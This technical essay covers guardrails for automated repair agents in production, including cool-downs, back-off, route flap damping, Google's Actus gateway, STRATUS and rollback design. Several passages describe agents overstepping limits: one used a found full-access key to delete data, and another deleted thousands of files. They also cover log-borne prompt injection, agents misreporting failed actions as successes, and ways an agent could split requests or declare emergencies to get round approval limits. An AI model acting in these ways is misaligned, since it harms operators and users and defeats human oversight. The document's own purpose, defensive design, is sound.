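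The autoscaler delays removing pods by using a stabilization window, which is five minutes by default. It keeps the highest pod count it has calculated within that window. Suppose 20 pods are running when traffic falls, and the calculated count drops to 12 except for a brief rise to 16 three minutes later. The autoscaler keeps 20 pods until the last count of 20 is five minutes old. It then drops to 16 pods, and to 12 once the last count of 16 is also five minutes old.

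A cool-down starts with an action and ends after a set time, regardless of demand. A stabilization window, by contrast, allows extra pods to be removed only after demand has stayed lower for the whole window, so a single spike postpones the removal. With a five-minute window, an application whose traffic spikes every four minutes will keep its extra pods indefinitely, which costs money but doesn't harm users.

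By default, once the five-minute window has passed, the autoscaler may remove every surplus pod in one step, down to the configured minimum. A measurement that is wrong for longer than five minutes could therefore cause it to remove most of an application's pods at once. *Configurable scale up/down velocity for HPA*, the Kubernetes design document for these settings, gives an example that combines a ten-minute window with a limit of five pods a minute, which would leave time to notice the error.

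### Adding capacity quickly and removing it slowly

By default, Kubernetes has no window for adding pods and lets their number double every 15 seconds. The defaults for adding and removing pods differ because mistakes in each have different consequences. An unnecessary pod costs a little money until the autoscaler removes it. Removing a pod too early can overload the others, which affects users until a replacement has had time to start.

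AWS recommends nearly the opposite. It suggests a shorter cool-down for removals, because terminating a machine is much quicker than launching one and a shorter pause saves money. This is reasonable as an estimate of the delays, but the sum of the three delays is only the minimum time needed to see what the last change did. If the next change could hurt users, an operator has reason to wait longer to make sure demand has really fallen.

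The same reasoning applies to repairs that remove capacity, such as draining a site, and to those that restore it. But restoring capacity quickly isn't always safe. A server with an empty cache may overload a database with requests, and new machines can be useless if something they need is missing, as when EC2 launched machines in October 2025 before their network configuration had arrived. Adding capacity quickly is a good default for a service whose servers don't compete for some other scarce resource.

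### Separate thresholds for acting and reversing

A program limited only by a timer can still undo its own work every time the timer runs out. Suppose a program moves traffic away from a site when more than 5 per cent of requests are slow, and returns it when fewer than 5 per cent are. If the share of slow requests varies between 4 and 6 per cent, the traffic will move back and forth for as long as the program runs. A seven-minute cool-down only reduces this to about eight moves an hour.

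Separate thresholds, such as moving traffic away above 5 per cent and returning it below 2 per cent, prevent small fluctuations from reversing the decision. Engineers call this hysteresis. The Kubernetes autoscaler has a related safeguard, a tolerance band within which it makes no changes. By default, the band covers measured loads within 10 per cent of the target, and recent versions let operators set different bands for scaling up and down.

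Two thresholds help only if the measurement still shows whether the fault remains after the change. A drained site receives no requests, so its figure for slow requests falls to zero within minutes, below any threshold, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. Before deciding whether to return full traffic, the program has to send the site test requests or a small part of its usual traffic.

### Exponential back-off and jitter

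A failed repair is some evidence that the diagnosis was wrong, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was. Exponential back-off therefore lengthens the pause after each failure. The wait after the nth failed attempt is base × 2ⁿ⁻¹, usually up to some maximum. With a base of seven minutes, an agent waits 7, 14, 28 and then 56 minutes, so it acts at minutes 0, 7, 21, 49 and 105. That is five attempts in the first two hours, compared with 18 under a fixed seven-minute cool-down.

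A long back-off can keep the agent waiting after the original problem is fixed. If restarts fail because a database is down, and the database returns at minute 50, the agent still has to wait until minute 105 to try again. Capping the pause, for example at 30 minutes, reduces the unnecessary waiting, as does resetting the back-off when a condition that caused the failures changes.

Back-off does not prevent many agents from acting at the same moment. If 50 agents see the same failure at minute 0, all try a repair, and then pause for seven minutes, they will all try again at minute 7. Jitter, a random addition to each wait, spreads out these retries. If each agent adds a random time of up to seven minutes to its pause, about one agent will retry every eight seconds between minutes 7 and 14.

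Programmers often randomize the whole wait before retrying a network request, choosing any length from zero to the current maximum. This suits requests because their results come back at once, but for repairs it would break the cool-down rule. Some agents would wait only a few seconds and then act on data that predate their last change. The random delay should therefore be added to the full pause.

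### Route flap damping

Internet engineers have long used a pause whose length depends on past behaviour. Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach and by what path. When a link repeatedly fails and recovers, its network keeps withdrawing and re-announcing the route, which engineers call flapping. Every change makes routers elsewhere recalculate their paths. In the early 1990s, this work could overload a router until it failed, which caused more route changes and added to the load on other routers.

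A fixed cool-down on every route would have stopped the flapping, but *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998), the RFC 2439 standard, explains why it was a poor solution. The timers would have had to run for tens of minutes or even hours, and a reliable route that changed once would have had to wait as long as one that flapped all day.

#### The decaying penalty

Their method instead gives each route a penalty that rises with every flap and fades with time:

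1. When a neighbouring network withdraws the route, the router adds a fixed number of points to the route's penalty.
2. Between changes the penalty p decays exponentially. After t minutes it is p × 2^(−t/H), where H is the half-life.
3. If the penalty exceeds an upper threshold, the router suppresses the route, which means that it stops using it and stops passing it on.
4. When the penalty has fallen below a lower threshold, the router uses the route again.

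RFC 2439 counts one point per withdrawal and leaves the settings to operators. The larger numbers in common use are manufacturers' defaults. By default, Cisco's routers add 1,000 points per withdrawal, suppress a route when its penalty exceeds 2,000, and reuse it when the penalty falls below 750. The penalty halves every 15 minutes, and suppression lasts at most 60 minutes. Three flaps in quick succession bring the penalty to 3,000, which takes two half-lives to fall to 750, so the router suppresses the route for 30 minutes. If the flaps come two minutes apart, the penalty decays slightly between them, and the suppression lasts about 28 minutes. Six quick flaps lead to 45 minutes of suppression.

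Routers from Juniper, another manufacturer, also add 1,000 penalty points when the route comes back, and they suppress the route when its total exceeds 3,000. Two quick flaps are enough to suppress a route for about 36 minutes. Two routers with the same half-life and reuse threshold can therefore treat the same route differently.

A similar penalty would suit repair agents. If each repair added 1,000 points to a service's penalty, a service that needed one repair a day would wait no longer than the normal cool-down. With Cisco's settings, a service that had just received three repairs in quick succession would get no more automated repairs for half an hour. A slow loop would still get through, because repairs exactly 15 minutes apart bring the penalty closer and closer to 2,000 but never above it. Villamizar and colleagues warn of this and recommend a half-life considerably longer than the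 interval between flaps.

They also let operators clear a penalty by hand once somebody has fixed the cause, because the penalty reflects only past behaviour. They urge network operators to publish their settings and to clear penalties at each other's request when given credible assurance that the problem is gone.

#### How damping prolonged outages

Operators came to regard route flap damping as one of the main reasons for the internet's stability. Mao, Govindan and colleagues found in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002) that it could also suppress routes that were nearly always stable. With the settings operators recommended at the time, a network that withdrew its route once and announced it again could remain unreachable from parts of the internet for up to an hour.

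The cause is the way BGP reacts to a withdrawal. The withdrawal does not at first show other networks that the destination is unreachable, so they try one detour after another and announce each to their neighbours. In one example, five networks all connect to each other, and a sixth connects only to the fifth. When the first network withdraws its route, the fifth announces three detours in turn to the sixth before it withdraws the route too. On Cisco's defaults, each change of path adds 500 points to the sixth network's penalty for the route and the withdrawal adds 1,000, so the penalty rises to nearly 2,500. When the first network returns, the sixth suppresses its only route for at least 15 minutes.

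Mao and colleagues confirmed the effect on real Cisco and Juniper routers in a small test network, and used simulations to study how much it depends on the way the links are arranged. They proposed a modified counter that ignores the typical sequence of detours after a failure, and it removed the problem in every arrangement they studied.

The router was counting the after-effects of one event as separate faults, and a penalty system for automated repair could miscount in the same way. An agent that drains a site, restarts its servers and returns the traffic has made one repair in three steps. If each step added 1,000 penalty points, the agent's first correct repair would trigger its suspension. Applying the penalty once per repair avoids this, and the rate limiter can still count each server that the steps affect.

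#### The revised advice

By 2006 router processors were faster, and the load from flapping mattered less. That year RIPE, a forum of European network operators, advised against damping with the existing implementations because "the cure has become worse than the disease". Many operators had switched damping off.

The advice changed again after researchers measured what different thresholds would do. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) revised RIPE's position, and *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) made the new settings a standard, RFC 7196. Both documents kept the algorithm and raised the suppression threshold to at least 6,000 points, or 12,000 for cautious operators. The measurements covered one week in 2010 on a router receiving real traffic announcements, where 3 per cent of the address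 blocks caused 36 per cent of the messages.

| Suppression threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Reduction in route updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Cisco's default) | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

Raising the value from 2,000 to 6,000 avoids suppressing nine in ten of the address blocks suppressed at 2,000 and keeps about two-fifths of the reduction. The data come from one router over one week, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere, but the differences are large enough to show that the old default was far too strict.

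Pelsser and colleagues also allow for a test mode, in which a router calculates penalties without suppressing anything, so operators can see a setting's effect before using it. They left the manufacturers' defaults unchanged to avoid disturbing networks that relied on them. According to *BGPeek-a-Boo* (2021), a paper on tracing network attacks, Cisco's routers still came with damping switched off seven years later. Settings based on measurement arrived about 16 years after the first damping standard, and by then many operators had stopped using damping.

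### The wait after a repair by Google's AI Operator

If an alert persists after the predefined waiting period, Google's AI Operator starts what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a post-actuation investigation, rather than repeating the repair or moving to the next item on a list. The original diagnosis may no longer hold, because the first repair may have fixed part of the fault, added a new one or done nothing. Each result points to a different next step.

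Google does not say how long the period lasts, so outsiders cannot compare it with the three delays. A single length would work poorly because traffic leaves a drained site within minutes unless connections stay open for a long time, while a restarted database may need much longer to become fast again. An operator could set a pause for each type of repair and use the longest one when the agent has combined several.

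An alert that fires on a ten-minute average can stay active for some minutes after a successful repair, so an agent that checks too soon will try to fix a fault that is already gone. An alert can also clear for reasons unrelated to the repair, for example because traffic falls in the evening. The agent then stops, and the fault returns when traffic rises in the morning.

Changes made by others during the pause also obscure the effect of the original change, so the cool-down has to apply to the whole service and restart after any change, whoever made it.

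### Rechecking the plan when the pause ends

Many repairs consist of several steps with pauses between them, and an agent usually plans all the steps at the start. Suppose it plans to drain a site, wait ten minutes for the traffic to leave, and then restart the site's servers. If another site loses power during the wait, the plan becomes dangerous, and the agent should instead return traffic to the drained site as soon as that site can serve it.

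As with a queued repair, the agent has to check that the reason for the next step still holds, using only measurements taken after the previous step. At Google, the actuation gateway does part of this check just before an action. It verifies that the action belongs to an incident that is still open and looks for other actions under way.

Even a fresh check can go out of date before the change takes effect, as happened to the slow DNS program at AWS. For a configuration edit, the system can prevent this by numbering each version of the file. The agent submits its edit with the number of the version it read, and the system rejects the edit if the current number is higher. The system has to compare the numbers and write the edit in one step, so that no other change can happen in between. A restart has no version number to compare, so the best available protection is to keep the time between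 the check and the command short and to let only one program at a time change the service.

### When a pause does harm

A pause is safe only if the fault stays about the same size while the agent waits. Suppose a fault affects 1 per cent of users and the agent must wait seven minutes after a failed repair before trying again. By the end of the pause, the fault will affect 1.2 per cent of users if it doubles every half hour, but about 11 per cent if it doubles every two minutes. Some faults also have a deadline. If a disk has 10 per cent of its space left and fills by another 2 per cent each minute, it will be full in five minutes, two minutes before the agent may try again.

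Shortening the pause for fast faults does not solve the problem, because the data take just as long to become current. An agent that acts after two minutes has no more information than it had when it made the first repair. However, early data can be good enough to show harm. If payments fail completely within a minute of a configuration edit, the agent has a strong reason to undo the edit and little to gain from observing for six more minutes.

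An operator can let the agent undo its last change during the cool-down, provided that the undo starts a new, full cool-down. Otherwise the agent could keep applying and undoing the same change. The rule also has to allow for disturbances that a repair normally causes, so that the agent does not mistake them for harm and undo a good repair. For example, a restarted application often uses a lot of processor time as it starts, so the Kubernetes autoscaler by default ignores processor data from pods in their first five minutes unless they are ready.

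The pause should not delay the call to an engineer either. Google limits AI Alert, a read-only system that gathers context for engineers, to about two minutes because any delay in mitigation is harmful. If the fault keeps growing after the first repair, the agent can call someone at once, even with most of the seven-minute pause remaining. The engineer may then act on incomplete data, for example by switching off the feature that is filling the disk.

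## Enforcing the limits outside the agent

An operator can write a limit into an agent's instructions, for example "restart at most five servers an hour", or build it into a separate service that every change has to pass through. The instruction is quick to write, but the agent can break it.

### Why an instruction is a weak limit

A language model usually follows its instructions, but nothing forces it to. Suppose an agent keeps to the restart limit 99 per cent of the time when its plan calls for a sixth restart. If the cases are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of breaking the limit at least once in 100 such cases.

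An agent can also break a limit by mistake. It has to keep its count of restarts in working memory, which it may lose during a long investigation or when somebody restarts the agent, and the count leaves out restarts by other agents. The agent may also be wrong about what a command does. The developer who reported losing 48,218 files had told his agent to work on copies, and the agent wrote a script that was meant to delete only a copy.

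The logs a repair agent reads are also a risk, because strangers can influence what they contain, for example through the web addresses they request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists this among the main threats to agents in production, because a model may treat text it reads as an instruction. Tallam proposes blocking the harmful action instead of trying to recognise the harmful text. A service that only counts restarts never reads the logs, so nothing in them can change the count.

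Checks inside the agent can still be useful. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives agents rules in plain language, such as one against copying a sensitive file into an unprotected directory. After each step, the agent judges whether it has broken a rule and, if so, repairs the damage with its own tools. In tests on three kinds of agent, detection and repair each succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. This approach suits rules that depend on meaning, which a counter cannot check. But the model that made the mistake also has to recognise it, and the first check for a new kind of mistake comes after the action. A capacity floor needs a stricter check, because a single breach can start a collapse.

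### Separate identities and no standing access

A gateway controls only the changes that go through it. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent found a key with full access and called the hosting company's API directly, so a gateway anywhere else would not have stopped it. The operator has to make sure the agent cannot obtain a credential that works without the gateway.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule out agents that run with the standing credentials of the engineers who built them, because one bad prompt could then bring down systems worldwide. At Google, each agent must have its own identity, separate from any person's, and receive only the permissions its current task needs, and only when needed. Other systems can then block agents from actions reserved for people, and the records show which agent made each change. Rate limits also depend on separate identities, since a limiter cannot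 count an agent's changes if they appear under an engineer's name.

Tallam proposes that when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's permissions must be a subset of the first's. If a planning agent may drain and restart, but passes on only the permission to restart, no agent further down the chain can drain anything. This rule doesn't limit how many actions the agents take, so an agent could still multiply its allowance by delegating. But because every request includes the full chain of delegation, a limiter could count all the sub-agents' restarts against the limit of the agent that started the chain.

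### One request through Google's gateway

Google's actuation gateway is called Actus. Suppose AI Operator traces slow payments to faulty machines in one cell and decides to drain it. On Papapanagiotou and colleagues' account, the request goes through these steps:

1. Actus gives AI Operator a list of permitted repairs, such as draining traffic or adding capacity, filtered for the situation. AI Operator picks the drain. It cannot run a script of its own.
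2. AI Operator submits an EvaluateAction request. Actus fills in the parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. Actus performs a dry run to predict what the drain would do.
4. It checks that the drain belongs to an open incident.
5. It checks whether other actions are under way that could conflict with the drain.
6. If AI Operator has asked to act without approval (L3) but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer.
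7. Once the drain starts, Actus keeps track of it and polls the infrastructure to see whether it succeeded.

The list of allowed repairs probably prevents the most damage for the least effort. If it doesn't include deleting a database, an agent can't delete one through Actus, whatever its diagnosis. The incident check stops an agent from trying to repair a healthy service or carrying on after somebody else has fixed the fault. This check would be much weaker if agents could open incidents themselves, and Google doesn't say whether they can. The check for concurrent actions guards against two agents each draining a cell and together leaving too little capacity. A dry run can show where the traffic will go, but it may not show that a database behind the machines receiving it will then overload.

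Google's paper also calls the gateway an "Actuation Agent", although it describes the boundaries the gateway enforces as deterministic. The paper doesn't explain how Actus turns a request into a plan. If a language model does part of that work, the plan can contain the same kinds of mistakes as the request.

Engineers can also use the "Red Button", a set of emergency controls in Actus, to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permissions across the fleet. Revoking L3 is the mildest option because agents can still investigate and propose repairs. Pausing is the most drastic because it may leave a cell half drained. All three affect useful repairs as well as harmful ones. In the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers had to switch off only the automatic failover causing the harm, so operators also need controls for a single service or type of action.

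All of this is Google's own account. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how many requests Actus refuses or downgrades, or how many harmful changes it has let through. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, found that every report it reviewed of such agents in production came from the operator that had built the agent, and that nobody had replicated the results independently. At least one system in the survey, DualLane, had a reported rate of 7.1 per cent "agent-induced errors" after more than a year of use. Without a comparable figure from Google, outsiders can assess the design of Actus but not how well it works.

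### STRATUS and its no-regression rule

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system for Kubernetes clusters that uses four agents. One detects faults, one diagnoses them, one makes repairs, and one undoes repairs that fail. Ordinary program code, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

#### The rule and what it guarantees

STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a severity score:

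μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V the number of violated service targets, L the number of unhealthy nodes, and the weights w are positive numbers. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite. Each repair attempt is a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. The repair agent takes a lock, so that no other STRATUS agent can make changes, and records the current state and its severity.
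2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Suppose the severity was b when STRATUS detected the fault. If a transaction starts at b or less and its changes stay, the severity is still at most b. If the undo agent reverses them, the severity returns to its level before the transaction. By induction, severity never exceeds b between transactions, however many attempts fail.

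Severity can still exceed b during a transaction. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Other agents can't see these intermediate states, which the paper calls "hidden", but users experience all of them, so an operator would still need a capacity floor that applies to every command.

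The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the system. If a fault is spreading on its own, severity can rise during a repair that is helping, and STRATUS would then undo the repair. The formal rule measures severity as soon as the last command finishes, with no cool-down, so a service that is slow to start could look like a failure. Because the score is a weighted sum, a repair that clears three alerts but loses one node may count as an improvement.

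#### Undoing changes and blocking commands

Before each change, STRATUS saves the state of the object it is about to alter on a stack. To undo a transaction, its undo agent restores each saved state in turn, from the most recent change to the first, without making any judgements of its own. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy, because an operator describes the desired state and Kubernetes works to reach it.

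STRATUS refuses any action it cannot undo. In some cases it substitutes one it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that some changes are hard to undo perfectly, such as changes to data inside an application or effects on outside services, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

STRATUS also blocks loops, chained commands and interactive sessions, because nobody can check every combination in advance. The agent has to issue one simple command at a time, which makes its actions easier to count. About one in ten of its commands would have hung without these blocks.

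STRATUS caps each transaction at 20 commands and allows at most nine retries. If each attempt is one transaction, the agent can run up to 200 commands per fault, including read-only ones. Neither cap limits how fast the commands run, so a rate limiter would still be useful.

#### Results

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two benchmarks that inject faults into test clusters. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it solved 9 of 13 problems on AIOpsLab, where the best earlier agent solved 6. On ITBench it solved 9 of 18, while the earlier agent succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers also ran versions of STRATUS with parts removed:

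| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 solved | 9 solved |
| Retries without undo | 3 solved | 9 solved |
| One attempt only | 2 solved | 2 solved |

On AIOpsLab, retries helped little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt, which suggests that failed repairs often made the next attempt harder. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the number of problems solved, so the evidence for it comes from 13 problems on AIOpsLab alone. In eight of the ITBench problems, STRATUS cleared the fault by restarting the failing pods, which worked because the benchmark didn't inject the fault again into the new pods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults that persist.

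STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80 per cent of the AIOpsLab problems, and five times or more in over 30 per cent. A failed attempt on a test cluster uses a few minutes and some computing time, but users of a production system would experience each failure.

### The AOI criticism

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, criticise STRATUS because it "tightly couples reasoning with execution", which they say makes it unsafe and brittle in long tasks. In their own system, AOI, an agent called the Observer plans but cannot run commands. It sends instructions to a Probe, which can only read data, or to an Executor, which can make changes only with commands on a permitted list. A fourth agent condenses the output for the Observer.

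The criticism is only partly right. STRATUS also keeps diagnosis apart from repair, since its detection and diagnosis agents can't make changes. The criticism does apply to its repair agent, which plans the repair, carries it out and decides whether to keep it. In AOI, a separate agent, the Observer, decides when a repair should begin, but the Executor still both writes the repair commands and runs them. If a command fails, the Executor analyses the failure and writes a corrected command, whereas STRATUS restores the earlier state.

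In a direct comparison using the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved 7 of the 13 AIOpsLab repair problems and STRATUS solved 3. Yang and colleagues credit the separation of reading from writing, and report that STRATUS's premature repairs corrupted the state of the system. But AOI also has a different memory and condenses its data, and the published experiments that remove or add components test the training methods, not the separation, so they cannot show which difference mattered. If STRATUS did leave corrupted states behind after undoing its repairs, its undo did not restore the system as faithfully as the proof requires, which would be a more serious problem than the coupling.

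In both systems the limits are in program code, so the language model can't override them. But that code is part of the same system as the agents, so an engineer who deploys a new version of the agents can change the limits by accident, and a second repair system in the same cluster would not be subject to them. A separate gateway such as Actus avoids both problems, as long as it can keep an accurate count.

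### Counting across several gateways

Many companies already use policy engines, programs that decide whether a caller may take an action. Tallam points out that these engines are designed to evaluate each request separately. They can forbid a deletion, but they cannot distinguish a fifth restart from a sixth unless something else counts the restarts.

Keeping that count is easy with one gateway, but a large operator will want several so that repairs can continue if one fails. In the earlier example of 100 servers, the eighteenth removal starts the collapse. If the limit is 17 and 16 servers are already gone, two gateways might each receive a request to remove another, read the count of 16 at the same moment, and allow the removal. Now 18 servers are gone, although each gateway applied the rule correctly. Engineers call this a race condition. If each gateway handles one request at a time,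 g gateways can exceed the limit by up to g − 1 removals.

The simplest solution is a shared counter that checks the limit and adds the new removal in one indivisible step. The counter then refuses the second gateway's request because the count is already 17. A gateway has to add a removal to the count before carrying it out, because if it acted first and crashed before counting, the removal would never appear in the count. If it crashes after counting but before acting, the count is one too high, which blocks a useful repair but does no damage.

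The operator can instead divide the allowance among the gateways. Four gateways that can each allow four removals enforce a total limit of 16 without communicating. But one gateway may refuse an urgent repair while the other three still have removals left. The operator can also send all requests about a given service to the same gateway. This works for limits per service but not for a limit on the whole fleet. If that gateway fails, its replacement needs the current count.

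A lock like the one in STRATUS prevents the race by letting only one agent make changes at a time. It also makes unrelated repairs wait, unless each service has its own lock. Locks need an expiry time in case the holder crashes. If the holder was only slow, it may resume its old plan after another agent has taken over, much as the slow DNS program at AWS did. To prevent this, the lock service can give each holder a higher number than the last, and the production system can reject any command with a number lower than the highest it has received.

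STRATUS's lock applies only to its own agents. If an engineer edits a setting during a STRATUS transaction, a later undo could overwrite that edit. A gateway can apply one lock to all agents and people who change the service.

Lost replies can also distort the count. Suppose a gateway removes a server, but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent sends the request again, and the gateway removes a second server. Tallam's architecture attaches an identifier called an "idempotency token" to each action before it takes effect. A gateway that recognises the token can return the earlier result without acting or counting twice.

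### When the counter is unreachable

If a gateway cannot reach the shared counter, it must either refuse changes or allow them uncounted. Tallam's architecture refuses by default, blocking an action if any system that must enforce the decision at that moment is unavailable. Tallam writes mainly about agents that handle business records and messages, where a refusal usually just delays the work.

Refusing repairs when the counter is unreachable can prolong an outage. A counter stored in the failed database, for example, would block the agent from repairing it. In the AWS outage of October 2025, a counter kept in DynamoDB would have been unreachable for more than two and a half hours. Allowing every change is no better, because that removes the limit during the large failures when operators need it. The operator should at least keep the counter on systems that the agents don't repair.

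One compromise is to give each gateway a small emergency allowance for when it cannot reach the counter. If each of four gateways may allow one removal, they can add at most four, so a shared limit of 13 keeps the total to no more than 17. The operator has four fewer removals in normal times but can still make a few repairs during an outage. Each gateway has to record that it has used its allowance, or a restart will renew it.

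The default can also depend on the action. A gateway that cannot read its counter could still return a healthy site to service but refuse to drain another site, and it could always refuse to delete data. Google's gateway applies its capacity checks and rate limits to both people and agents. This is sensible until the gateway fails, when engineers need an emergency route that works without it and accepts only human identities. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not say what Actus does when it cannot reach the data it needs.

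### Interrupting a half-finished change

Google requires that any action by an agent be "highly interruptible". Tallam explains in more detail what this involves, but supports the design mostly with theoretical argument. The reference implementation tests only the decision-making core, not a complete system with live agents.

A gateway can stop an action by not sending the command. Once the command has left the agent's system and started to affect other systems, somebody has to deal with the consequences. Tallam therefore has the system save a checkpoint, a record of the agent's state, just before each such command.

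A pause suspends the agent and saves its state until a specified condition holds. For example, a gateway could pause a drain until it has confirmed that the other sites have enough capacity. In Tallam's definition, a paused agent also resumes when an optional time limit runs out. That would be dangerous for repairs, because the condition may still not hold. Tallam's "defer" operation is safer, since it evaluates the action again at the deadline and may pause it further or send it to a person.

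A pause can only take effect between steps, so the gateway can't pause "restart these 20 servers" partway through if the agent sends it as a single command. If the gateway instead sends a separate command for each server, it can let the current restart finish and hold back the rest. Stopping in the middle of a restart would leave that server switched off.

The gateway also needs a rule for who holds the lock during a pause. If the agent keeps it, an engineer may not be able to repair the service, but if the agent releases it, others may change the service so that it no longer matches the saved checkpoint. An engineer should therefore be able to take over the lock, and the agent should then have to restart from diagnosis.

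#### Rollback and compensation

A rollback returns the agent to a checkpoint and reverses the changes it has made since then. If there is no saved state to restore, the system needs a compensating action, a new change that counteracts the old one. Tallam takes this idea from the saga pattern in databases, which splits a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with a compensating transaction.

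Suppose an agent drains traffic from a site, lengthens a timeout in a configuration file and then begins restarting the site's servers. If a person stops it after the seventh restart, the gateway would let that server finish starting, then restore the old timeout, and return the traffic last so that users don't reach servers that are still changing. The seven restarts need no compensating action once the servers are running again, but the requests they interrupted are lost.

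*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains why undoing changes is harder for agents than for databases. A database writes to one storage system, which can undo its own changes. An agent may edit files, add rows to a database and call a web service in a single task, and each of these tracks versions differently or not at all. According to the paper, researchers have studied coordinated rollback within several kinds of system, but not across the mix of systems that one agent may use. The paper proposes attaching the same identifier to every action in a task, so that a program can find them all and reverse each by the means available.

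Rollback is also difficult when several agents make changes. Suppose one agent lengthens a timeout in a shared file, and a second agent then corrects a database address in the same file. If the first agent's rollback restores the whole file, it also removes the second agent's correction. *Tracking State Footprints* requires that undoing one agent's work leave the others' intact. Version numbers can reveal the conflict by showing that the file changed after the first agent's edit. The gateway could then reverse only the timeout change, or leave the decision to an engineer if the two edits depend on each other.

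#### Actions without an inverse

In a review of related work, *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) mentions Revisable by Design, a grading scheme that sorts agents' actions into four groups. The examples here apply the scheme to repairs.

| Type of action | Example | What a gateway can do after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent: repeating it changes nothing more | Set the number of servers to 100 | Send it again safely if the reply was lost |
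| Reversible | Edit a configuration file | Restore the saved version |
| Compensable | Move work to another site | Move it back, though users may have noticed |
| Irreversible | Erase the only copy of some data | Nothing |

Tallam gives a sent email as an example of an action without an inverse, and notes that calls to outside services may also have effects the caller can't reverse. In *SENTINEL-RL*, which describes a system for responding to cyberattacks, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) give two more examples, wiping data and destroying a credential. Some everyday repairs are also irreversible. Restarting a server erases whatever it held only in memory, and Reddit lost messages this way when it restarted its queue system.

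Tallam allows an irreversible action only if a policy explicitly authorises it. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require a person to approve each one. They also require the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes, which an engineer can run with one click. This is impossible for irreversible actions. For reversible ones, an agent that has misunderstood the system may write a script that is as wrong as the action. Restoring a saved state, as STRATUS does, is safer where it works because it does not depend on the agent's understanding.

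Some actions are irreversible only because of how a system carries them out. STRATUS turns deletions into moves, and Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. A gateway can similarly disable credentials for a day before destroying them. An email can't be recalled once it is sent, so the gateway has to hold it until someone has checked it.

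## Change approval, release stages and freezes

Large companies controlled changes to production long before they had AI agents, using a process called change management that determines who approves a change, when it may go ahead and how quickly it may spread. Most of its rules are meant for changes that a person plans days ahead, but a repair agent may attempt one within minutes of an alert.

### The three classes of change

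ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, sorts changes into three classes.

| Class | Who approves it, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Someone approves the procedure once, in advance | Restarting a web server |
| Normal | Someone assesses each change before it goes ahead | Moving a database to new machines |
| Emergency | Someone on duty approves it quickly, and a fuller review follows | Blocking an attack in progress |

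A repair that an agent makes without asking can only be a standard (pre-approved) change, because nobody assesses it at the time. But a standard change is normally a fixed procedure with a known trigger, whereas an agent decides when a restart is needed. The approver can therefore assess the restart in advance, but not the agent's diagnosis. A sensible test is whether the harm would be tolerable if the agent chose the action for a bad reason. Restarting one of 100 web servers passes this test, but deleting a storage volume does not.

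The approval also needs to limit the rate and blast radius of the action, because an action that is harmless once can do harm when repeated. For the pool of 100 servers in the earlier examples, an approval might let the agent restart web servers during an open incident, at most five at once and one more every two minutes, as long as at least 83 stay in service. The token bucket and the capacity floor are then terms of the approval, and the gateway can check them without a person.

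An approval like this can go out of date, for example when traffic outgrows the capacity floor. The operator can give each approval an expiry date and suspend it whenever a circuit breaker opens on the action it covers.

### When a repair exceeds its approval

If the agent asks to restart 20 servers at once, the request falls outside the standard change and becomes a normal or emergency change. The gateway should hold the request and send it to a person with the dry-run result, the evidence for the diagnosis, the limit the restart would exceed and a way to undo the change. The person's approval should cover only the plan they reviewed and, like a queued repair, expire after a few minutes.

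The agent should not decide which class its request belongs to. Almost any repair during an incident is urgent, so an agent that could declare an emergency could get fast approval for any change that had been refused. An agent could also get around the limits by splitting a request. Four batches of five restarts look like four standard changes, but if they share a token bucket, only the first goes ahead immediately.

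Some changes are within their approvals individually but exceed them in combination. For example, whoever approved restarts at one of a service's two sites probably assumed that the other site was serving traffic. To exclude such cases, an approval can state that it does not apply while another repair to the same service is unfinished.

### The record of each action

The request for a normal change documents what somebody intended and who agreed to it. A standard change by an agent has no such request, so the gateway has to create the record as the change happens. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require Google's agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, why they chose an action and how confident they were. The record has to be permanent and complete enough for someone to reconstruct what the agent did.

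For a change that relies on advance approval, an engineer or auditor would also want to know:

- which approval covered the change, and in which version
- the exact command, its targets and the dry-run result
- how much of each limit the agent had already used
- the state before the change and the result of verification afterwards
- who approved it, if it went to a person.

The gateway should write these entries itself, because an agent can log a failed restart as a success. A language model's explanation of its own decision is useful for finding mistakes, but it can be wrong about what led to the decision. The gateway should also record refused requests, since twenty refusals in an hour may mean that the agent is stuck or that the limit is too low.

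### Staged releases and observation periods

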